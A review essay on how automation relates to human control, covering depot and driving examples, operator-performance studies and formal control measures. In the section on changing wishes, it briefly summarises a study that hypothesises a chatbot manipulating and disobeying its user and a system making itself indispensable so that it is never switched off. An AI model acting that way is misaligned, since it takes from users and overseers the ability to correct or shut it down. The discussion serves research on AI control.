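An invented example shows how the claims come apart. An operator at a parcel depot has to decide where to send 100 parcels an hour. A careful decision takes a minute and a rushed one takes 20 seconds, so the operator has time for 40 careful decisions and 60 rushed ones. Of the careful decisions, 99% turn out as the operator intends, compared with 80% of the rushed ones:

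0.99 × 40 + 0.80 × 60 = 87.6

The depot then buys a machine that gets 95 of the 100 right. The operator checks its choices and catches half of the five errors, bringing the total to 97.5. The machine has gained autonomy, and the operator gets the intended result more often. One such case refutes the claim that more automation must mean worse outcomes for the person, but not the claim that it often does.

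Now the depot starts taking parcels from abroad, with address formats that are new to the machine. The machine sorts 80 of every 100 correctly, and the operator catches only a tenth of the 20 errors, so 82 end up right. That is below the 87.6 for ordinary parcels sorted by hand, although an operator working alone might also do worse with foreign addresses. If the operator had still caught half the errors, the total would have been 90. To match 87.6, they would need to catch 38%.

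The example also assumes that the operator never overrules the machine when it is right. If they overruled one in 20 of its 95 correct choices on familiar work, the total would fall from 97.5 to 92.75, and the depot would do better without a reviewer.

### When a wish changes

Suppose the depot locks the machine so that nobody can overrule it. On familiar work, the machine still sends 95 parcels in 100 where the operator wants, more than the operator manages by hand. Yet hardly anyone would say that the operator controls the machine.

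Sen (1987), in *Freedom of Choice*, raises a similar objection to standard economic theory. If every option disappears except the one a consumer would have chosen, the theory treats the consumer as no worse off. Sen replies that the consumer may have lost freedom even though the result is the same. Pettit (2001), in *Capability and Freedom*, adds that a prisoner who would rather be outside can't become free by learning to like prison. Pettit argues that for a person to be free, their preference must determine the result, whatever that preference is.

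This suggests testing automation by changing the wish and seeing whether the result changes too. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, propose such a test for AI systems: if people changed their mind, "would the agent still obey?" For a system that makes many decisions, one can ask what share of changed wishes would take effect.

A storm closes a road, and the operator at the depot now wants all 100 parcels to go somewhere other than where the machine would send them. Assume the operator is as accurate with the new destinations as with the old ones and notices the same share of wrong choices. Assume also that, if someone can give the machine new instructions, it follows them as well as it followed the old ones.

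| Arrangement | Parcels that go as intended on a normal day | Changed wishes that take effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Operator alone | 87.6 | 87.6 |
| Machine that nobody can overrule | 95 | 0 |
| Machine, and an operator who can only overrule single choices | 97.5 | 50 |
| Machine, and an operator who can also give it new instructions | 97.5 | 97.5 |
| Unfamiliar parcels, overruling only | 82 | 10 |
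| Unfamiliar parcels, with new instructions | 82 | 82 |

The 50 is a rough figure. An operator who knows that every choice is wrong might catch more of them, but would have to make dozens of corrections an hour instead of two or three. But two arrangements that produce equally good results on a normal day differ greatly once the operator wants a different result. An operator whose machine accepts new instructions has more control on familiar work than they would by hand, while one whose machine doesn't accept them has less.

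An operator can have control without acting at the moment of each decision. Pettit cites Sen's example of an unconscious patient whose doctors respect the patient's known wish to avoid a treatment. He also describes "virtual" control, in which an arrangement runs by itself but a person would step in and change it if they weren't content with it. An operator who lets the machine run all morning has this kind of control, provided they would notice if it went wrong.

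Pettit would add that control must not depend on somebody else's favour. If the machine's supplier could remove the override in a software update, the operator's wishes would take effect only as long as the supplier allowed it, though the operator might not notice any difference for years.

A machine could also influence what people want. Carey and Everitt imagine a chatbot trained to keep people talking. One version manipulates its user and does the opposite of what they ask, but it works out what would be good for them and shuts down when it should. Its results are fine unless the user simply wants it to obey.

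In Carey and Everitt's formal version of the test, a user whose wishes change must still do at least as well as if the system had shut down. They prove that a system passes exactly when it always obeys a request to shut down and ensures that the user is "vigilant", meaning that the user asks for a shutdown whenever letting the system continue would be worse. The proof covers only changes of mind that don't themselves make the user less vigilant.

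The result explains why an off switch gives people only part of the control they need, since someone has to know when to use it. Carey and Everitt also point out that a system could exploit a loophole by making itself so indispensable that no sensible user would switch it off. They therefore also require that shutting the system down never leave the user worse off than a neutral baseline. Checking any of this is difficult because it requires knowing what the user really values, and a system with that information would need much less instruction.

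### Counting the goals a person could reach

Shneiderman wrote in 2020 that researchers still lacked objective measures of control. A recent candidate, described in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), is roughly the number of goals a person can freely choose to reach, given what they know and how well they can think. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, develop the mathematics. For each possible goal g, they take the probability C(g) that the person would reach it if they wanted to, and reduce it for delay. The person's power, in bits, is then

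I = log₂ Σ C(g)²

They suggest squaring each goal's chance of success to reward reliability. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has two effective goals, or one bit, while someone with four goals, each with a 50% chance of success, has one effective goal, or zero bits.

Suppose the depot operator might want any of eight routing plans, and that delay is ignored. Working by hand, the operator has 8 × 0.876², or about 6.1, effective goals. With a machine that accepts new instructions, the operator has 7.6 on familiar work and 5.4 on unfamiliar work. With the locked machine, the operator has 0.9, because the operator can reach only the built-in plan.

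The measure treats all goals as equally important, which seems wrong for most practical purposes. A pilot's ability to reverse the engines in mid-air would count for as much as the ability to choose an airport. Designers would have to decide which goals matter, and people will disagree about that. The 2026 paper is also theoretical and includes no measurements of real operators.

Heitzig and Potham are more persuasive on whose control counts. Their measure of people's combined power rises when power moves from a stronger person to a weaker one, and some losses are so large that no gain to an equally powerful person can offset them. A pain pump that shifts control from patients to hospital staff can keep the same level of human control on Shneiderman's square, but it would probably score lower under Heitzig and Potham's rule because the patient already had less power.

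### Authority with little effect

A person who can overrule every automated decision may still rarely change one. In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2018) calculate how often an operator would do so, using the example of a weapon system that classifies objects as targets or harmless. The operator sees the machine's classification, has separate information, and always makes the final decision.

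The human share is the fraction of the uncertainty about the final action that remains after one knows the machine's verdict. A share of 0 means the verdict predicts everything the operator does, and a share of 1 means it predicts nothing. The share drops below 20% if the machine is more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from harmless objects, and it is close to 0 if the machine is more than three times as good. Douer and Meyer conclude that a simple demand to keep a human in the loop can be "misleading and futile".

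But a low share may only mean that a sensible operator agrees with a good machine. Douer and Meyer also calculate the share when the operator and the machine's designers weigh mistakes very differently, for example because the operator is much more worried about hitting civilians. With a machine three times as good as the operator, the share is under 10% when the operator and designers weigh mistakes the same way, and rises to between 40% and 50% when their thresholds for firing differ more than tenfold. The operator therefore had some control even when the share was low, but little reason to use it.

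The human share is therefore a poor measure of control on its own. An operator who ignored the machine and tossed a coin would have a human share of 1. Douer and Meyer avoid this by assuming a rational operator who knows exactly how good the machine is, so real operators may do worse. Their model also leaves out time. It gives the same share to an operator who must approve each attack and one who can only stop attacks that would otherwise go ahead, although these jobs are very different when there are only seconds to decide.

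### Goals, plans and actions

The depot operator who gives the machine new instructions chooses the plan but no longer chooses where each parcel goes. Lundberg and Johansson divide control into six layers in three pairs. The top pair covers why people use a system, including the effects they want; the middle pair covers what the system does, including general plans and trade-offs between aims; and the bottom pair covers how the system does it, down to physical movements. For most purposes, it is enough to speak of goals, plans and moment-to-moment actions.

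A control belongs to the layer it affects, whatever it looks like. A lever that sets a vehicle's speed belongs to the bottom layer, while an identical lever that tells the automation how to balance two goals belongs to the middle one. Similarly, an air traffic control system might let the controller tell it that an aircraft should land, or only let the controller set the aircraft's speed and direction.

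Automating the lowest layer of a task can give people more control over the layers above it. An operator who no longer has to route 100 parcels an hour loses authority over individual parcels, but gains influence over where they go overall because there is now time to compare plans. More plans are also worth considering when a machine can reliably carry out any of them.

The layers also help explain a case that Lundberg and Johansson describe as a reversal of control. When an aircraft's warning system issues a command to pull up to avoid hitting the ground, the pilot has practically no alternative but to obey. The machine therefore controls the pilot for the next few seconds, but obeying still serves the pilot's goal of staying alive.

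Control over goals and plans is much less useful if events move faster than the person can react. Suppose the depot operator needs five minutes to notice that a plan is wrong and replace it. In that time, about eight parcels go to the wrong place if the system makes 100 decisions an hour, and 30,000 if it makes 100 a second, even though the operator has the same authority and the same screen. Whether the delay matters also depends on whether anyone can undo the results, which is easier with a parcel than with a missile.

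In *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS*, Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle (2025) focus on timing in human-centred cyber-physical systems, such as cars with driver assistance. They model the driver and the automation as players in a game. Each picks an action and a delay, and the one with the shorter delay can act first. They define a level of automation as a set of actions the machine may take, and a computer searches for a strategy that avoids a crash whatever the modelled driver does.

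Hajnorouzi and colleagues give the example of a car that detects early that its driver is inattentive. A slight alert may be enough for the driver to avoid the collision, and if the driver doesn't respond, the car has to brake. A car that detects the inattention too late can only brake. Better sensing is more automation, yet here it gives the driver a chance to handle the danger. They have tried the method only on a simplified driving task with a simulated driver, so their test shows how such a design could work, but not that real drivers would respond.

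### Where the three camps really disagree

The defenders of a single scale are right that someone must hold authority over each decision. Some of their apparent disagreement with Shneiderman is only about what "control" means. When Rødseth and Wennersberg deny that operator and automation can both control a ship, they use "control" to mean responsibility for running it. Shneiderman could accept this and still say that a captain with a good autopilot has more power over where the ship ends up.

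Shneiderman is right that people's power to correct a machine can grow with automation. In his best examples, people can still change what the machine does when their wishes change, as when a resident resets the thermostat and the heating follows. But showing that a design can combine high automation with high human control doesn't show that people will remain able to correct it. If operators nearly always catch fewer errors as their machines improve, such designs may be rare outside homes and cameras. Only evidence about operators can resolve this disagreement.

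The interdependence school is right that an operator's catch rate can change with the machine's design. In the depot example, the rate was assumed to fall from a half to a tenth, but a designer might raise it again by having the machine flag unfamiliar addresses. The IHMC team did something similar when it let its operator change or skip steps in a robot's script, so that more of the operator's changes of mind could take effect. The school has less to say about how much power the person should have, since even a well-coordinated team can carry out a plan that the person in charge no longer wants.

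Those who define control as tracking human reasons use the word in yet another sense. If the test is whether the car would act differently if a person's wishes changed, a driver whose car obeys the law instead of the driver has lost control over that decision, though lawmakers may have kept theirs.

### Whether two axes are enough

Two axes are enough to show that automation and human control can rise together, but they may not be enough to describe a particular machine. *A taxonomy of human–machine collaboration* (Simmler and Frischknecht, 2020) also uses two axes, each with five levels. One is automation, or how much of the task the machine does. The other is technical autonomy rather than human control, and it covers how independently the machine does the task, including whether it learns from experience.

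Simmler and Frischknecht compare two self-driving cars that both do all of the driving. One follows a fixed program, so the same information always leads to the same behaviour. The other learns as it goes and exchanges data with other machines. The two could occupy the same point on Shneiderman's square. Yet people who learned the second car's limits last month can't be sure those limits still apply, which makes it harder to know when to step in. Simmler and Frischknecht are therefore right to separate a machine's independence from the amount of work it does.

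Their scheme has the opposite gap, because they take human autonomy as given and leave it off the chart. The depot's locked machine and the one that accepts new instructions could therefore get the same two scores. Human control would be a third axis, and other schemes they review would add axes for complexity, field of application or physical form. A 2014 typology by Gransche and colleagues seems more useful here. It divides control into normative, strategic and operative kinds, which is close to the division into goals, plans and actions, and it reserves the normative kind for people. The depot operator might have nearly complete control over plans and almost none over individual parcels, and a single score for human control would hide this.

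More axes also make a scheme harder to use, as Jamieson and Skraaning warned about separate hierarchies of levels. A designer may do better to state whose wishes take effect, at which layer and how soon. For the depot, the designer might state that the operator can redirect all future parcels within five minutes but can't recall one that has left on a lorry. A regulator could check that statement, whereas no one can yet check a point on Shneiderman's square.

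## How operators perform as automation rises

To correct a machine, an operator has to notice that something is wrong and know what to do about it. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued that automation tends to weaken both abilities. She was writing mainly about industrial plants. Designers there often thought operators were unreliable and wanted to remove them, but still left them whatever tasks the designers couldn't work out how to automate. In practice, operators had to watch the machine and take over when it failed.

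### Watching, forgetting and taking over

Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happened. An alarm can monitor the display instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Plants traditionally made operators write down readings to keep them alert, but people can copy numbers without taking them in. If a plant uses a computer because it can weigh more factors than a person, and do so faster, even an attentive operator can't check each decision as it happens. They can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

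Taking over is even harder, because manual skills fade without use. When experienced operators move a plant from one output to another, they make a few well-timed adjustments and the output settles smoothly at the new level. Beginners overshoot, correct too far and overshoot again. After years of watching, an experienced operator may perform like a beginner, and may be unable to tell whether the readings are swinging because of a fault or because of their own corrections.

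Operators who take over in an emergency will also lack a feel for what the plant has been doing. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get that feel. An emergency leaves no time for this, even though it calls for more skill than usual and fewer distractions.

Bainbridge suggested several remedies. Operators could run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator. If shutting down is simple and cheap, the plant should do it automatically. If a dangerous failure would unfold within seconds, the response must also be automatic, and if that response cannot be made reliable, the plant should not be built. Automation should also fail obviously, because a controller that compensates for a fault can hide it until it is beyond control. The most reliable plants may need to spend the most on training, since their operators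 get the least practice.

Bainbridge argues from other people's studies and doesn't estimate how large these effects are. Bainbridge also doesn't treat automation as harmful overall. In one cited study, people did better by hand when they had one thing to control, but better with an autopilot in a cockpit simulator, where they had much more to do.

### Eighteen experiments on the lumberjack effect

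The lumberjack effect turns this argument into a testable prediction that more automation should help in routine work but do more harm when it fails. Wickens and colleagues defend it using the 2014 meta-analysis led by Linda Onnasch, a psychologist in Berlin, which pooled the results of earlier experiments. Onnasch's team searched databases, journals and conference proceedings from 1990 onwards and asked colleagues for technical reports. They found 18 experiments that compared at least two degrees of automation on at least one relevant outcome.

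Few of the papers reported the size of their effects, so the team worked with rankings. If an experiment compared three versions of a system, the team ranked them from least to most automated, then ranked them again by how well people did. Differences that weren't statistically significant counted as ties. A correlation of +1 means that the two rankings match, −1 means that one is the reverse of the other, and 0 means that they are unrelated. These are the averages for the four main outcomes:

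| Outcome | Experiments that measured it | Average correlation with degree of automation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after the automation failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as operators rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The clearest result is that operators perform routine work better as automation rises. They also perform worse after a failure, an effect that is weaker but statistically significant and appeared in five of the nine experiments. Workload fell in half of the experiments that measured it, rose in two and didn't change in the rest. Situation awareness fell in five experiments, rose in two and didn't change in four.

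*Effects of Levels of Automation on Air Traffic Controller Situation Awareness* reports that when the automation was unreliable, people took longer to spot an upcoming collision if the automation had been doing more than gathering information for them. This was partly because they knew less about each aircraft's altitude and destination.

Onnasch's team also looked for the point at which the harm begins. Six experiments had compared automation that only gathers or analyses information with automation that also helps to select an action. The correlation between automation and performance was +0.68 for routine work and −0.90 after a failure. The harm could plausibly begin when automation starts helping with decisions, since people may keep track of a situation partly by choosing what to do about it. But only two of the six experiments measured performance after a failure, which is little evidence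 for so strong a correlation, and Onnasch co-authored both.

Rankings also omit the size of an effect. If errors after a failure double in one experiment and rise by 5% in another, both can score −1. The team counted some errors, such as following the automation's wrong advice, as signs of lost situation awareness, which makes it less surprising that awareness and performance fell together.

### Licensed crews and a stuck valve

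Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the prediction on eight licensed crews in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant. Each crew worked through four scenarios with a computerised guide to the plant's procedures. Each scenario used a different degree of automation, one of them fully manual, and the order varied between crews.

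Every scenario began with a routine test of the pressure relief valves, which took about half an hour. One valve stuck open, and the right response was to block the line by closing another valve on it. Then something else went wrong, such as a leak in the turbine hall, and the stuck valve could cool the plant too quickly and let coolant escape. Finally the reactor shut itself down, which brought the relief valves into use again. A crew could therefore face the same problem three times in one scenario, but some crews never solved it.

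Contrary to the lumberjack effect, Jamieson and Skraaning found that the crews' situation awareness rose with automation. They found no effect of automation on workload or on performance after the failure.

Besides their objections about the valve, the awareness test and the small number of crews, Wickens and colleagues pointed out that Jamieson and Skraaning gave little weight to operators' own reports of more trouble staying in the loop as automation rose. They also noted that the experiment didn't measure routine performance, so it couldn't compare routine work with failures.

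Jamieson and Skraaning responded in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020) by adding data from two more scenarios in the same series. This gave them a much better chance of detecting an effect, but they still found none on response time or task performance, which largely resolves the concern about having too little data. They also thought it unfair to criticise their awareness test when the 2014 meta-analysis had accepted such indirect measures. The complaint about double standards is reasonable, but it doesn't make their test any better. They later suggested that the operators' ratings may simply reflect dislike or distrust of unfamiliar automation. That may be true, but these were experienced crews describing their own work, so their opinion deserves some weight.

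The remaining objection is that the plant failed, not the automation. Jamieson and Skraaning later explained that when the valve stuck, the conditions for the procedure's next step were not met, so the automation could not continue. The guide stopped, but it didn't give wrong advice. This may be why more automation did no harm. A guide that stops gives the crew a hint that something is wrong, which is what Bainbridge meant by failing obviously. If it had carried on as though the valve had closed, the result might have been different.

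### What counts as a failure

In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), Skraaning and Jamieson argued that researchers define automation failure too narrowly or too broadly. They reviewed three aviation safety events that don't fit the narrow definition. For example, a faulty sensor can feed wrong readings to software that then works as designed. The pilots still have to cope with the automation's behaviour, even though nothing inside it has broken.

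Fifteen commentaries followed. Van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024), in *Framing Automation and Human Error*, took much the same view, since operators care whether a function works, not which part of it broke. *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024) emphasizes cockpit displays. Pilots can have an incomplete understanding even when the automation performs as designed, because the displays don't show what it is doing.

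Endsley, who defends the lumberjack effect, sided with Skraaning and Jamieson about the valve because she thought a stuck valve was typical of many real failures that involve automation. But she largely agreed with the other four objections and added some of her own. She thought that another stuck valve would hardly have surprised the crews after the first scenario, and that they had no competing tasks to distract them. She also argued that the lumberjack effect is a matter of probability, so a few experiments that don't find it can't refute it.

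Skraaning and Jamieson replied that the crews were dealing with several plant problems in parallel. They also pointed out that crews differed widely in whether and when they closed the right valve, which is hard to explain if the crews had learned the answer in the first scenario. Both points seem right. In their view, anyone who makes a general prediction about automation has to show that it holds in realistic work.

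Endsley's best evidence that automation can leave operators out of the loop outside laboratory studies of students came from accidents. She went through a list of 26 automation-related aircraft accidents and incidents and classed 58% as cases in which pilots were out of the loop or had lost situation awareness. But a list of accidents leaves out the flights on which automation prevented one, and it doesn't show that a higher degree of automation did more harm than a lower degree would have.

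Even in nuclear control rooms, there is conflicting evidence on how automation affects operators' situation awareness. Chinese experiments compared paper, electronic and computer-based emergency procedures. Operators using highly automated procedures performed well and had less mental workload, but their situation awareness fell.

### A single failure in air traffic control

Most experiments present several failures in one session. People often miss the first one and then do better, so averaging over several failures can make operators look more alert than they would be at work. *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (Bowden, Gegoff and colleagues, 2025) avoided this by letting the automation fail only once.

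The 192 participants worked on simulated air traffic control at the University of Western Australia. A lower degree of automation highlighted aircraft on course for a conflict or near miss and left the person to resolve the conflict. A higher degree resolved conflicts by itself. The table compares how often people missed the failure, with those who had only the higher degree as the baseline.

| Automation provided | What failed | Share of people who missed the failure |
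| --- | --- | --- |
| Resolving only | Resolving | Baseline |
| Highlighting and resolving | Resolving only | 8 percentage points lower |
| Highlighting and resolving | Both | 15 points higher |
| Highlighting only | Highlighting | 42 points higher |

People who still had working highlights also detected the failure 23.6 seconds faster than the baseline group. That is a useful gain when two aircraft are converging, and it came from adding automation to an already highly automated system.

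The last row doesn't fit the lumberjack effect well. The group with only highlighting had the least automation and should have coped best, but it did worst by a wide margin. Bowden and colleagues think people relied on the highlights to decide where to look. The comparison is imperfect because a missing highlight and an unresolved conflict are different failures. Still, a designer who knew only the degree of automation would have predicted the wrong order. Knowing which function people relied on to direct their attention would have been more useful.

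### Drivers at Level 2

Partly automated cars put ordinary drivers in the position that Bainbridge described. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, pooled 41 studies with 1,482 participants. The studies compared manual driving with driving at Level 2, where the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road. Nineteen took place on real roads and 22 in simulators.

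Vasta and Biondi put all the results on a standard scale, on which 0.2 is a small difference, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

| Outcome | Difference at Level 2 | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mental workload | 0.04 lower | 0.15 lower to 0.08 higher |
| Looking away from what matters for driving | 0.51 more | 0.29 to 0.73 more |
| Side tasks, such as using a phone | 0.28 more | 0.05 to 0.51 more |
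| Side tasks on real roads | 0.11 more | 0.07 less to 0.29 more |
| Side tasks in simulators | 0.76 more | 0.48 to 1.03 more |

The finding about where drivers look is the most solid. It showed no sign of publication bias, the tendency of journals to print striking results and leave out dull ones. Drivers looked more at the instrument panel, which may be part of supervising the car, but they also looked more at other things away from the road (a difference of 0.40).

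The evidence on side tasks is much weaker. It comes mostly from three groups of people in simulators, where picking up a phone isn't dangerous, and it shows signs of publication bias. On real roads, the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

Workload hardly changed, although the lumberjack effect predicts that it will fall. Supervising a car may itself take effort. Vasta and Biondi also suggest that bored drivers look for something else to do, which would raise their workload again. Participants rated manual driving as clearly more demanding than automated driving when they had a side task in both modes, but about as demanding when they had none.

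These studies support the part of Bainbridge's argument about monitoring. They compared ordinary driving in the two modes, so they don't measure how drivers coped when the system failed. A driver who is looking elsewhere will probably take over more slowly, but only crash records can show whether that delay outweighs the system's benefits the rest of the time.

### When more automation pays

Even if operators do worse after a failure, a company may be right to automate further, because failures may be rare. An invented example shows how rare they have to be. With the less automated of two systems, operators make errors in 4% of routine cases and in 20% of cases where the automation fails. With the more automated one, the figures are 1% and 50%. Let f be the share of cases in which the automation fails, and assume that it is the same for both systems. The more automated system produces fewer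 errors overall if

0.01(1 − f) + 0.50f < 0.04(1 − f) + 0.20f

The more automated system prevents 3 errors in every 100 routine cases but adds 30 in every 100 cases where the automation fails. If f is the share of cases in which it fails, the two systems produce the same number of errors when 3(1 − f) = 30f, which gives f = 1/11, or about 9%.

| Cases in which the automation fails | Errors per 100 cases, less automated | Errors per 100 cases, more automated |
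| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 4.16 | 1.49 |
| 5% | 4.80 | 3.45 |
| 9.1% | 5.45 | 5.45 |
| 20% | 7.20 | 10.80 |

Few companies would keep a system that failed in one case out of 11, so the more automated system is nearly always better on these figures. But this calculation gives every error equal weight. If an error after a failure is ten times as harmful as a routine one, the more automated system is better only if failures affect fewer than about 1% of cases. If it is a hundred times as harmful, the limit is about 0.1%. This is roughly why people can be more nervous about automation that runs a reactor than about automation that sorts parcels.

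By the same arithmetic, more reliable automation can be safer even if, as Endsley's automation conundrum holds, it makes operators less able to take over. Suppose engineers cut the more automated system's failure rate from 5% to 1% of cases, but operators become so complacent that they make errors in 90% of failures instead of 50%. Errors still fall from 3.45 to 1.89 per 100 cases, because operators need to take over far less often.

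Training or a better display would change the result too. If it cut errors after a failure from 50% to 30%, the break-even point would rise from 9% to 23%. If it cut them to 20%, the more automated system would do better unless the automation failed every time. The 2014 meta-analysis can't supply the figures for this calculation because it used rankings. A company would have to get them by testing its own operators, preferably without telling the operators when the failure was coming.

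### Predicting harm and designing it away

This evidence gives some support to defenders of a single scale. In laboratory work, a higher degree of automation predicts better routine performance and, less strongly, worse performance after a failure. An engineer who is about to let a system make decisions as well as analyse information has good reason to test how operators perform when it fails. But the prediction has not yet been confirmed in a realistic test with licensed nuclear crews, and the results of the Western Australian experiment were the opposite of what it predicted.

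Onnasch's team went further and concluded that routine performance and low workload trade off directly against situation awareness and manual skill, so a division of work can serve only one side. If so, machine autonomy and human control would be close to zero-sum in practice. The experiments can't establish this, because none of them trained people by letting them experience the automation failing, and there were too few experiments to tell whether clearer displays helped. Such training or displays may still remove the loss of awareness and skill.

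Operators can lose the ability to use an override button, which is a problem for Shneiderman's framework. A control room might rate high on both of his axes, human control and automation, when it opens, then lose much of its human control over the next five years as the operators' skills fade, even if the software stays the same. His framework would need to count practice and attention as part of control, and designers would have to keep measuring both after the system is in use.

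When the highlights worked, this added machine function helped people notice that the other automation had failed and improved their chance of stepping in, as the interdependence school would expect. But when the highlights failed too, people did worse than if they had never had them. Designers who make people depend on one function to check another have to consider what happens when both fail together.

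The evidence also matters for meaningful human control, whose tracing condition requires someone who understands what the system can do and accepts responsibility for it. A person may meet that condition when they start the job but no longer meet it after years of watching a machine that hardly ever fails. Bainbridge called it an "impossible task" for a person to check a computer that makes better decisions than they do. An employer that assigns this task anyway creates the illusion of human control that Gaube and colleagues warn about.

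## Whether cars are safer with a human driver in reserve

If people are bad at watching a machine that rarely fails, which Bainbridge called an "impossible task", a car with no driver might be safer than one that keeps a driver in reserve. This is a serious challenge to the goal of combining high automation with high human control. Cars are a good test because companies now run both kinds on public roads.

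### The argument for removing the driver

In *Keeping the Driver in the Loop*, Banks, Shaw and Large write that automation can deliver its full benefits only if the driver has no part in the driving. They cite the design researcher Donald Norman's point, similar to Endsley's automation conundrum, that automation is most dangerous when it works reliably most of the time. But they thought fully autonomous cars were still a long way off, and concluded that the driver must stay in the loop for now. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by US insurers, similarly writes in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that Level 2 systems carry risks that driverless cars don't, because supervising is monotonous and many drivers trust the technology too much.

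A little arithmetic shows when the argument works. Suppose a car on its own would crash e times per million miles. A supervising driver prevents a share c of those crashes but causes w new ones, perhaps by grabbing the wheel when the car was about to do the right thing. The crash rate with the driver is then

(1 − c)e + w

and the driver makes the car safer only if ce > w. Take a mediocre car that would crash 20 times per million miles. A driver who prevents half of those crashes and causes 0.5 new ones brings the rate down to 10.5. Now take an excellent car that would crash once per million miles. Its driver has stopped paying much attention and prevents only a fifth of the crashes. If they still cause 0.5 new ones, the rate rises from 1 to 1.3.

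These numbers are invented, but they show that the argument applies only to cars that drive themselves extremely well. Removing the human driver from a mediocre one would make it far more dangerous.

### What Level 2 asks of the driver

Canellas and Haga also criticize keeping a driver in reserve, but they blame the way Level 2 divides the work. The table lists each requirement of the 2018 definition, along with their objections.

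| What the definition requires | The objection |
| --- | --- |
| The system steers and sets the speed, and switches off when the driver asks | The car takes over both of the basic driving tasks for the first time, which changes the driver's job |
| The driver does the rest of the driving at all times | The driver gets whatever engineers couldn't automate, and these tasks may not add up to a coherent job |
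| The driver supervises and steps in when safety requires it | People can't monitor for long, and they tend not to look for evidence that the automation is wrong |
| The driver decides when the system should be on | The driver is unlikely to know, because the driving tasks depend on one another in ways the driver can't see |
| The driver takes over all of the driving immediately when necessary | The definition doesn't cover how the car should help the driver do this in an emergency |

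Engineers call the second of these practices "leftover allocation". Canellas and Haga compare the result to working on a two-person team in which only your colleague has seen the instructions. You may have to finish the job without warning, and if the team fails, it is entirely your fault.

They also argue that a court can hold a designer liable if scientists already knew of a systematic link between a kind of accident and a precaution the designer didn't take. They believe that nearly 70 years of research has established such a link for Level 2. The research makes lapses of attention foreseeable, but it doesn't show how often those lapses end in a crash. Carmakers are also free to do better than the definition of Level 2 requires, for example by building a Level 2 car that watches its driver closely and warns them early.

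Canellas and Haga don't call for removing the driver. They want regulators to learn from aviation, where an airline industry task force questioned in 1989 whether the maximum available automation is always appropriate. They also want designers to ask how the driver and the car can work together, which puts them close to the interdependence school.

### Twenty-five seconds in 37 minutes

In 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot hit a crossing lorry near Williston, Florida. The car's emergency braking system neither warned the driver nor braked, and the driver took no evasive action. Banks and colleagues cite a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which found that the car had detected the driver's hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds of a 37-minute journey. When he switched Autopilot on, he had received a message to keep his hands on the wheel at all times.

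A driver can watch the road with his hands in his lap, but the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, also investigated and suspected that this driver had been distracted for an extended period. According to Banks and colleagues, it concluded that human error was the main cause. They object to this way of investigating because, if investigators examine each part of a car separately and find that it works as designed, only the driver is left to blame, and nobody asks how the system's name and marketing affected his expectations of it.

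Even an attentive driver needs time to take over. For a fully distracted driver, less than seven seconds is too short, according to a review cited by Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*. At 70 mph, a car travels more than 200 metres in seven seconds.

The Williston crash is good evidence that a driver with full authority over a car may have almost no control of it. But it gives little support for removing drivers, because the same Tesla would have hit the lorry even without a driver.

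### Whether partial automation prevents crashes

Individual crashes can't show whether Level 2 systems do more good than harm. The systems' steady steering and braking might prevent more crashes than drivers' inattention causes, or fewer.

Cicchino (2024), in *Convenience or safety system?*, examined police-reported crashes from 17 US states between 2013 and 2022. The cars were Nissan Rogues from model years 2017 to 2019 and BMWs from 2013 to 2017, some with partial automation and some without, and their mileage came from odometer readings. Cicchino counted crashes that partial automation might prevent, mainly those in which a car ran into the vehicle ahead or drifted out of its lane, on motorways and similar roads where people are meant to use it. For the BMWs, the study covered only lane departures. The analysis also accounted for other equipment, such as automatic emergency braking, that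 can prevent some of the same crashes.

BMWs with partial automation did not have significantly lower crash rates than BMWs with only a feature to stop them drifting out of their lane. Nissans with partial automation crashed less on motorways, but they also crashed less on roads with speed limits of 35 mph or below, where drivers would rarely have had the system on. The system's lane centering worked only above 37 mph unless the car was following another vehicle. Something else about these cars or their owners probably explains at least part of the difference. For example, some Nissan Rogues had better headlights than others, and Cicchino couldn't tell which ones did.

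The check on slow roads is the best part of the study, because a simpler comparison would have made the Nissan system appear to prevent crashes. The main weakness is that the data show which cars had a system but not whether drivers used it. If many owners left it off, a real benefit or harm would be hard to detect.

Insurance claims give much the same picture. Cicchino describes two earlier studies of the same models, which measured claims for damage to other people's property:

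| Equipment | Nissan Rogue | BMW |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Collision warning and automatic emergency braking | 8% fewer claims | 13% fewer |
| The same, plus cruise control that keeps its distance | No further reduction | 25% fewer |
| The same, plus partial automation | No further reduction | No further reduction |

Even the BMWs' improvement from 13% to 25% may have little to do with cruise control. The cars that had it also had better emergency braking, which used a camera as well as radar.

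Two other studies that Cicchino cites had similar findings. One found no meaningful difference in crash risk between General Motors cars with and without Super Cruise, the company's Level 2 system. The other adjusted Tesla's published figures for the amount of motorway driving and found that crash rates with and without Autopilot were closer than Tesla had reported. The president of IIHS (2024) called partial automation "a convenience feature like power windows or heated seats".

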